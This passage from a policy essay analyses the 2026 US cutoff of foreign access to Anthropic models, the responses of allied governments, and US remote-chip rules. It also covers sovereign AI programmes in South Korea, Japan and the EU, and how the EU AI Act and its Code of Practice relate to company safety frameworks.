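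Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Given what Mythos could do, it was reasonable to fear that Russian intelligence would use it. But the second provision concerns named countries, and Commerce used it to restrict access for every foreigner, including Canadians and Japanese, which Mayer Brown called "without precedent".

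If the theory stands, it changes the position of every state without a frontier developer. Each time a ministry in Lisbon uses an American model over the internet, that use might be an export that Washington can forbid at short notice. Under the old understanding, it needed no licence. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with the offensive cyber capabilities of these two models. Lifting the controls did not settle which reading is correct.

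Those affected also had less opportunity to object than in 2025. BIS had given the public four months to comment on the Diffusion Rule before anyone had to comply, and the Commission and the European Parliament used that time to protest. The June letter took effect on the day it arrived. An Anthropic customer that had employees in Canada and had been using Fable 5 then sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute, while allied governments relied on diplomacy.

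### What allied governments did

Their first opportunity came within days, when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Évian in France. On 17 June the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of the main AI companies. President Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also attended, as did Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, which was a guest of the G7.

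President Emmanuel Macron of France and Modi protested mildly, and neither claimed a right to the models. Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next", its own AI companies would suffer, according to InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026). People familiar with the discussion reported Modi as saying that democracies needed access to AI models to protect their critical infrastructure.

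Other Europeans were even more careful. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that they were expected to stay out of Trump's quarrel with Anthropic and ask for Europe to be treated as a "trusted partner". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' "mutual interest" for Europeans to have safe use of the best models. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington and said Europe had to catch up.

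Several delegations had already raised the idea of "trusted partners" with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner. Diplomats told Reuters that either countries or companies could hold the status, which would be meant to strengthen allied cyber defences against rivals such as China. The summit ended without an agreement. Clubic reports that Washington also refused a direct request for a bilateral exemption. Nine days later, Commerce adopted the allies' phrase and exempted "trusted partners", but the organisations that Anthropic described as approved were American.

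Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that Amodei and Hassabis asked for a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, and that Canada supported the idea. Hassabis and Altman also suggested a body for technical standards and a forum for evaluating models, again led by the United States. Macron instead announced a platform for democracies to work out common standards over the following months. All these plans would give allied governments some say in how to test models, but a US-led forum might not stop Washington from cutting off its members' access.

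Canada's support is surprising after Carney's call at Davos for coalitions of middle powers. A deal with a company had also just failed to protect the country's access to Mythos, which the Canadian government announced on 2 June and lost ten days later. Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the American decision a "massive wake-up call". Gomez sells an alternative to American models, so he had an interest in saying this.

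Other forms of cooperation gave no more protection. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British customers still lost access along with everyone else. The US Treasury secretary had promised Japan access to Mythos, but the Commerce Department's letter made no exception for Japan, so the promise evidently did not bind the Commerce Department.

Changes in what governments bought are harder to find than protests or requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technological sovereignty, said Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers, one company or one third country", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Commission was planning a large expansion of data centres and chip production, and several governments were already paying for their own models. But these are projects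 for the next decade, and Virkkunen did not announce an end to any contracts with American suppliers. India's cybersecurity agency made the most immediate change, testing its systems with other models, mainly because it could not get Mythos.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. He thought the open ones carried relatively little risk. A letter like the one of 12 June could not withdraw open models, but they may be weaker than American ones. Hassabis estimated in January that China was about six months behind the United States.

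### Were the allies collateral damage?

Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that most of these governments misunderstood why the administration had restricted their access. In Leicht's account, the administration wanted to shut down Fable for domestic cybersecurity reasons and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. On this view, officials didn't intend to frighten or confuse allies and hadn't seriously considered that they might. Leicht thinks the governments that protested or tried to bargain assumed that a measure so bad for them must have something to do with them.

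Much of the record fits this account and has little to do with Germany or Japan. The dispute began when an American company reported a weakness in an American product. According to Sacks, the government first asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model, and sent the letter only after Anthropic refused. If the government's main worry had been foreign access, it would be unlikely to have offered to leave the model on sale abroad once the company repaired it. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber capabilities. He also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had been in a public fight with Anthropic since the winter, celebrated the order. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke".

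Some evidence points the other way. *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos*, a summary on the German site AInauten, lists concern about a South Korean telecoms partner among the reported reasons for the order. If that is right, officials had at least one ally's company in mind, but the summary gives little detail and no stronger evidence supports it. The legal grounds also concerned diversion to foreign intelligence services, but a department using export law has to cite a foreign danger whatever its motive.

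Leicht is probably right that Washington was not targeting its allies on 12 June, so a promise never to target them would not have protected them. An ally would need a protection that works even when no one in Washington is thinking about it, such as a standing exemption written into the regulations or a period of notice before any order takes effect. The delegations at Évian asked for something close to a standing exemption when they raised trusted-partner status, and to that extent negotiation was a better response than Leicht allows.

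He is less convincing when he writes that no economic incentive truly binds this administration. The government lifted the controls within weeks. Rozenshtein had predicted in mid-June that it would want a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Macron made much the same argument to Trump in person. It is impossible to say how much the allies' complaints contributed, since American customers had also lost Fable and American companies stood to lose sales. But foreign buyers matter to those companies, which gives the buyers' governments some indirect influence.

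Leicht still considers access deals and mutual dependence the best option, but no longer thinks they would work in every case. He does not conclude that every country must now build its own frontier model. He sketches a joint project led by the EU, Canada and Australia, and says readers may take it either as a plan or as a demonstration that such a project is impossible.

### The November rule and the countries that host data centres

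The next restriction was deliberate. For years American law had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them. A Chinese developer could legally use Nvidia's processors in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Diffusion Rule came out in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He believed that much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports, at second hand, an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by late 2026.

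BIS released a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the details. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100 chips, a small number for a modern data centre. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites. The requirement also covers intermediaries that train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

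The rule also applies to chips already installed. A data centre in Johor that bought its processors legally needs American permission if it later begins renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers must be able to show whom a data centre serves and who owns those customers. If the operator won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use.

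A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. Even the Emirates, which have committed themselves to American technology, need licences unless BIS has approved all the parties to a deal in advance. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

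The same document finally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its caps and its control on model weights. Lawyers still saw a resemblance, and The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) took its title from the old rule. The new rule sets no national quotas and does not divide the EU, and BIS will consider each application on its merits. It may still be harder on the five named countries than the caps were, because an operator in Jakarta could at least have calculated what a quota allowed. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reported that Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expected new projects to be delayed by months because banks will not lend until they know when the chips will arrive.

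The exemption for American companies also affects who can own computing power in the region. Microsoft can bring new chips into its data centre in Malaysia after filing a report, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for a licence and wait. Hendrichs named telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects among those who will find it harder to own chips, and thought that firms renting from an American cloud provider would notice less. A Thai ministry that wants the newest processors will therefore find it easiest to rent from an American cloud, even if it had planned its own data centre to depend less on American companies.

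The rule's formal obligations fall on companies, not on the governments that host these data centres. But Liu Han-Wei, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told CNA in *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* that the rule links licensing decisions to how well each country's own export controls work, which "does raise expectations of those governments". The Commerce Department has also said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. A host state that wants its operators to get licences therefore has good reason to check who rents computing power on its territory, and to help American inspectors do the same.

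Singapore and Malaysia responded within two days, and neither resisted. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore did not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used it to evade them, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He offered to help American officials carry out checks there. Part of the rule mattered less to Singapore, because most of the chips that Nvidia records as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Wong was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use, and his ministers began talks with Kessler on "trusted access" for them. Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. A week earlier, he had said that they would have to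 disclose their chip imports and power use.

Singapore ended up on the list despite cooperating with Washington. Since February 2025, its police and customs had been investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials had also inspected the company's Singapore site that June. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* adds that, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with the investigation despite repeated requests.

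## South Korea, Japan and the EU fund their own models

Singapore and Malaysia responded to the November rule by helping Washington enforce it. South Korea, Japan and the EU depend on the same American chips, but they are also spending public money on their own models and data centres. The June 2026 cutoff of Anthropic's foreign users strengthened the case for this spending. In August South Korea's second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that export controls on AI were becoming a reality and that the country needed its own strong models for national security and economic sovereignty, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

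### What sovereignty over AI can mean

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the models, computing power or data on which it depends. Officials use the phrase for aims that call for very different purchases. One aim is legal control, meaning that the company running the system answers to domestic courts and no foreign government can give it orders. A domestic data centre does not guarantee this because, as Liu points out, the US Cloud Act can apply to data stored abroad if an American company owns the servers. A government may care more about assured supply, a system that keeps working through a trade dispute or a chip shortage. Or it may only want to be able to switch suppliers, so that a company that raises its prices risks losing the contract.

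Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that governments should decide which danger they are paying to avoid. If a foreign supplier raises its prices, a buyer whose software works with several models can switch suppliers. A supplier might also ration access to save computing power for a training run or for customers at home. Countries cannot stockpile AI services as they stockpile oil, so they would need contracts with suppliers in several places, or enough chips to run models themselves. Leicht thinks no country can afford to insure itself fully against the worst case, a complete cutoff. But a country can keep secure data centres for its most sensitive work and a friendly, somewhat weaker developer to fall back on.

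### South Korea's contest

South Korea runs its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project as a competition. In 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build large general-purpose models. It tests them about every six months, drops the weakest and lets the others use Nvidia chips. It wants two finalists by the end of 2026, which may then use the label "K-AI", according to KBS World's *LG führt bei Koreas Projekt für eigenständige KI*.

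The ministry interpreted sovereignty strictly in the first round, in January 2026. It dropped Naver Cloud, which had passed the technical assessment, because its model used part of a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. If that part came from an open-weight model, Alibaba could not have taken it back, so excluding it did little to secure supply. The rule makes more sense as a way to ensure that Korean engineers can build current and future models entirely by themselves.

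The ministry then reopened the competition to fill an empty place. At first nobody applied, and industry insiders said many companies saw limited returns for the risk (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). The start-up Motif Technologies eventually joined, and by August it had the best model of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. Its Motif 3 scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026). Motif had also designed its own architecture and much of the underlying software.

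The ministry eliminated Motif anyway. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points and expert and user assessments for the rest, and that Motif did less well on usability and practical application. Motif asked to see the detailed scores. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days.

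Motif's elimination undermines the ministry's main claim of progress, that Korean models had moved closer to the best in the world. *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* gives the scores. In January the leading American model had 51 points and the best Korean one 32. In August the figures were 63 and 47, so the gap had fallen from 19 points to 16. But the 47 was Motif's score, and the best of the three teams still in the programme was 26 points behind the leading American model.

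All four models still beat the main European and Canadian ones, even though the teams had only about 768 Nvidia B200 chips from the government in the first half of the year. The three remaining teams will get about 1,000 in the second half. According to OhmyNews, companies and government offices already use models from the project for work such as analysing court rulings and reviewing research budgets. Korean companies own these models under Korean law, so the state has legal control over them and would have models to use if access to foreign models were cut off. Upstage is also working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, though the chips the ministry supplies are American. The ministry is discussing a new support scheme for top-tier models, which suggests it does not think the present one will reach the frontier.

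### Japan's bet on robots

Japan has put its money into a single consortium, Noetra. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda lead it, with the support of 44 companies and organisations. Its models are meant for robots, factories and other physical systems. Brookings thinks American companies are less dominant in this area than in general-purpose AI, although China is already strong. Japanese manufacturers have production data that competitors cannot easily copy. They could train a shared model without letting the raw data leave each plant, which would make it easier for competing companies to take part.

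Japan's government has allocated ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion) to Noetra until March 2027, according to *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026). The total could reach ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years, but the government will review the funding annually. Noetra plans a 140-megawatt data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Industry estimates in TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* put the racks at $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, before memory, networking and cooling. Unless Noetra's member companies pay for much of this, most of the first allocation will go to Nvidia.

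Noetra has promised a reasoning model in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027, a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one for robots in factories, warehouses and hospitals by fiscal 2030. When the project was announced in July, neither Nvidia nor Noetra gave a firm date for the data centre. Japan has bought a large amount of computing power and a research programme, but nobody will be able to judge the results for some years.

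Noetra will make its trained weights widely available to Japanese developers, who can adapt them without asking a foreign company. IT-Online's *Japan, Nvidia launch world’s first national AI infrastructure* (2026) adds that developers will get the weights alongside Nvidia's open models and software tools. This will save them time, but a robot maker that builds its products around Nvidia's tools will find it harder to move to another chip supplier, even though Japan would have legal control over the model.

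### The EU's gigafactories

The EU programme pays for computing power that European companies, researchers and public bodies can use to train or run a model, rather than for a model itself. On 30 July 2026 the EU's supercomputing body opened a tender for up to seven "AI gigafactories", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000. The tender measures capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's older H100, so a site with newer chips would need fewer.

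The announced total for the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, with €10 billion in public money and €20 billion from private investors. The public share is a promise to buy computing time, which should make it easier for the builders to raise the rest. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that each smaller site can receive up to €100 million from the EU in the first phase and €400 million in the second, with twice as much for each larger site. Across all seven sites that comes to €1 billion and then €4 billion, which the participating states are supposed to match. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is secure, because the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which the member states have not agreed on. The Commission estimates that each site will need at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The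 shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*.

In late October, after receiving no bids, the organisers extended the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for such large contracts often wait until the last few days. The next delay is more worrying. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* says that bidders for the larger sites later got until 30 December. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay very regrettable but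 hoped that the projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She added that when the Commission first asked for expressions of interest in 2025, it expected four or five proposals and received 77.

Some of that interest has faded. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports complaints from three participants that few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender calls for each site to split its capacity equally between training models and running them, but experts in the same report put training at about 30% of current demand. The participants are anonymous, and bidders have an interest in asking for more public money. But The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reports that Deutsche Telekom's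 chief executive, Tim Höttges, had the same concern and said his company would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand.

Gigafactories would give Europe a more secure supply of computing power if companies build them. A hospital group could run an open model there during a dispute with Washington, and customers could switch between sites. Legal control would depend on who owned and operated each site.

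### Small sums and American suppliers

Five American companies may spend $700 billion or more on capital projects in 2026, or about $2 billion a day. Japan's first allocation to Noetra equals about thirty hours of that spending, as does the secure EU money for the gigafactories, including matching funds from member states. The full €30 billion would arrive over several years and is about 5% of what the American companies may spend in 2026 alone. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the American companies also build for customers in Seoul, Tokyo and Paris, and not all their spending is on AI. Even after any plausible correction, these programmes would remain far from the frontier.

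All three also rely on American chips and so on American export licences. Bidders for the gigafactories may buy from Europe or from "like-minded" countries, but the Commission has already signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware. *The AI Gigafactory*, an essay based on a discussion among experts, warns that the sites could depend entirely on outside suppliers, almost all of them large technology companies from outside Europe.

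Owning American chips is nevertheless safer than renting an American model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable in a day, while a chip in a Korean data centre keeps working if Washington refuses to license the next shipment. Washington can still create problems for the chip's owner, as it showed in November when it extended its rules to installed chips, and the hardware will eventually be out of date. Brookings suggests that middle powers could gain time by jointly buying reserves of chips, training smaller specialised models and designing their own chips for industrial use, but it acknowledges that none of this would close the gap in computing power.

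France's Mistral is dependent in another way, through its growing reliance on Microsoft. According to Brookings, Mistral has expanded into hosting other developers' models and selling computing capacity. It was also in talks to join a €10 billion French gigafactory project. Losing Microsoft would be expensive for Mistral, so it is a less independent fallback than its nationality suggests. French law still applies to the company, however, and Microsoft's role does not let Washington shut off its models.

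### Open-weight models as the cheap alternative

A government that mainly wants a model nobody can withdraw can download an open-weight model, often a Chinese one, and run it on its own machines instead of training its own. Brookings calls the Chinese models "near-frontier" and argues they weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model, but Leicht says open models are usually a generation behind.

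The Korean results allow a rough check. Motif 3, which is open-weight, scored 47 points in August, 16 behind the overall leader. It ranked sixth in the world among open-weight models, so the best of them was at most 16 points behind. The best closed model had already scored 51 in January. If the index measured the same things in both months, one of the world's stronger open models was more than seven months behind the best closed model.

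How much this matters depends on the work. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* distinguishes between uses for which "good enough" AI will do and uses that need the frontier. A tax office could sort letters with last year's model. A cybersecurity agency would find it harder to rely on an older model, because attackers may have stolen a better one or found a way round its safeguards.

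Relying on Chinese models also carries risks. Beijing cannot remove a copy from another government's servers, but Chinese developers could stop publishing new models once foreign governments depend on them, and the existing copies would slowly become obsolete. Even with access to the weights, engineers can't predict everything a model will do. Brookings expects that regulators, security services and insurers may refuse to accept a Chinese controller in a power grid or a hospital at any price. It recommends using Chinese models where buyers can adapt them safely and cheaply, and keeping public money for systems where it matters who operates them. This seems a better rule than Seoul's exclusion of any foreign component, at least for a government that wants working services more than a domestic industry.

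### Build together, build in part, or import

Hardly anyone thinks that a middle power can reach the frontier alone. *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, proposes that the EU invite countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to try together by pooling research, data and computing power. Countries outside the EU could use the EU's gigafactories if they paid a reasonable share and opened their own facilities to Europeans. The club would also try new approaches, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world, in the hope of finding a cheaper way to the frontier. ECFR would leave common regulation for later because most of these governments are more interested in innovation.

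*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, similarly proposes sharing specialist data and the most expensive stage of training. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who have left their home countries and would have to be persuaded to return.

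The weakest part of these plans is the hope that a new method will make up for having less computing power. Leicht argues that large amounts of computing power also help in the search for new methods, that any new method would probably need a lot of it too, and that the leading companies have repeatedly introduced new methods while keeping their lead. A club might still make a discovery, but its members would need enough chips to exploit it before an American company did.

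Brookings proposes a more limited form of pooling, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would share large training runs, computing power and testing, but each would keep control of its applications and how it used them. The partners would concentrate on systems for hospitals, railways, power grids and defence, and Brookings thinks they could start with a joint project around Noetra. It wants governments to help mainly as customers, because EU public bodies alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. A company can borrow against the revenue from a binding order, as Airbus could with its first airline orders.

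Brookings also estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. The EU's record is not encouraging either. It took almost eighteen months to open the tender for the gigafactories after announcing them, and then had to wait for its members' budgets. Adding Japan and South Korea would bring in money and skills, but also two more governments with their own companies to protect.

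Leicht wants most countries to import frontier AI through long-term agreements between governments and developers, with guarantees for public bodies and private companies. Leicht fears that a merely decent national model will do harm by failing slowly, because ministers will keep waiting for it to catch up and may push hospitals and companies into using it. South Korea has avoided some of this harm by keeping the cost low and letting teams compete. But its government also says the results strengthen its place as one of the world's three leading AI powers, which is the kind of reassurance Leicht worries about.

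After the June cutoff, Leicht conceded that sceptics like himself had dismissed the alternative too readily. He argued in *The Moonshot* that if the best systems bring decisive power and Washington is unreliable, a country that wants real sovereignty has to compete with methods known to work, and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre". Reed reports that Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. Spread evenly, that is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. Leicht doubts that Japan or South Korea, the two countries Brookings wants to start with, would reliably join, because both need American security guarantees.

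Liu rejects the goal of self-reliance and warns that pursuing it can turn ordinary trade into a weapon. In her example, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. She regards the result as a broken regional supply chain. A Korean official could draw the opposite lesson, that a country can escape a particular dependence if it is willing to pay. The example is better evidence for making a few critical products at home than for or against building a whole AI industry. Liu prefers small coalitions in which each country supplies something the others need.

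### Speed and the frontier premium

These authors disagree partly because they expect different futures. Winter-Levy distinguishes these futures by how fast the frontier moves and how large an advantage the best systems have over cheap ones, which is called the "frontier premium." Combining the two variables gives four scenarios, which Winter-Levy calls Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage. The variables are related, because a method that relies on enormous computing power can both speed up progress and increase the frontier premium.

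In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. The leading companies learn to stop others from copying their models' abilities, and Washington has strong reasons to keep the best models for itself. Imported models are then most valuable and least reliable. A model like those from the Korean project would be a useful emergency reserve but would fall further behind each year. Leicht's $500 billion attempt makes the most sense in this scenario, though the Americans would also be hardest to catch. Without it, a country's best chance is probably to ensure that cutting it off would hurt the United States, for instance by using its place in the chip supply chain.

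If progress is fast but cheap models keep up, training another model is close to a waste of money, since a free one will soon overtake it. How quickly hospitals, factories and ministries learn to use the available models then matters more. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that adoption is the race middle powers can win. In that case the gigafactories would be useful for running models, which is a reason to drop the requirement that half their capacity go to training.

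ECFR's club has a better chance if progress is slow and the gap is large. A five-year project might catch up with a slow-moving frontier, and governments would have time to negotiate import agreements in the meantime. If progress is slow and the gap is small, nobody needs to be at the frontier badly enough to spend hundreds of billions getting there. Brookings' selected layers, Liu's coalitions and a Korean-style contest would all be affordable, and a country could choose among them according to its industries.

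Evidence from 2026 points to fast progress and a significant but not overwhelming gap. The leading score on the index rose by 12 points in about seven months, while several open models stayed within 16 points of it. Given those figures, a government should probably spend first on chips to run open models and on staff who can use them, and seek firmer terms for the frontier systems it imports. Japan has less freedom to adjust because it has committed to a roadmap that ends in fiscal 2030. Its plan can still succeed if robots need models that American and Chinese developers have not built by then.

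## The EU writes binding rules for models made elsewhere

The EU will not have its own frontier model soon, but it can set conditions on the models that foreign companies sell there. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. European officials spent the spring of 2026 asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. Since August they have been able to order Anthropic to answer questions about its models, and to fine the company if it refuses.

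### What the Act requires of a model

Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. The law firm Steptoe explains that the office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

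The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It may need that power because developers can make a small model much more capable by training it on a larger model's answers.

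The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out the extra duties, which require providers to evaluate the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. EUbusiness notes that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline does not apply to newer models such as Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

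### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer should hold it back. More detailed guidance is in a Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act. They must show in some other way that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

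The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of it. No major Chinese developer is on the list, so the Code doesn't cover many of the open-weight models that a European ministry might run on its own servers. The Act still applies to those models if their developers offer them in the EU.

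### From a company's policy to law

xAI may have found the safety chapter easier to accept because it asked for something that leading developers had already promised to do. The first of their frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, drew on advice from the testing organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, and borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic would test each model for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model had one before Anthropic had the matching safeguards, the company would pause.

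In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk "intolerable" unless they could reduce it. In the extreme case, they would not develop or release the model. The Code's safety chapter then made a similar framework the main way to comply with the Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and send the framework to the AI Office.

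California and New York followed with their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

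The five texts handle capability thresholds as follows:

| Text | Who sets the thresholds | What the company must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (2023) | Anthropic | Pause until it has the matching safeguards | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company | Not develop or release a model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold | None |
| EU Code, safety chapter (2025) | Each company, for four kinds of risk that the Code names | Go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
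| California's SB 53 (in force 2026) | Each company | Follow its own published framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force 2027) | Each company | Follow its own published framework | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The penalties grew, but the company still sets the thresholds in every case. This is reasonable because in 2023 nobody outside the leading developers had much experience of testing for these dangers, and a threshold written into a statute could be obsolete within a year. But it means two companies can obey the same law while accepting quite different amounts of risk.

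In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that a careful developer who pauses alone may only let less careful ones set the pace. That may well be true, but the pledge had been the strictest part of the policy that governments took as a model, and no government had a say in removing it.

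In California, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. After that, the state can hold it only to the new version. The EU Code gives more protection because the Code itself allows a signatory to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Anthropic signed the Code, so it remains subject to that condition whatever its own policy now promises. Anthropic still judges first what is acceptable, but the AI Office can disagree and demand further safeguards. How much the Code adds to the company's own policy therefore depends largely on whether the AI Office is able and willing to do that.

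### Enforcement since August 2026

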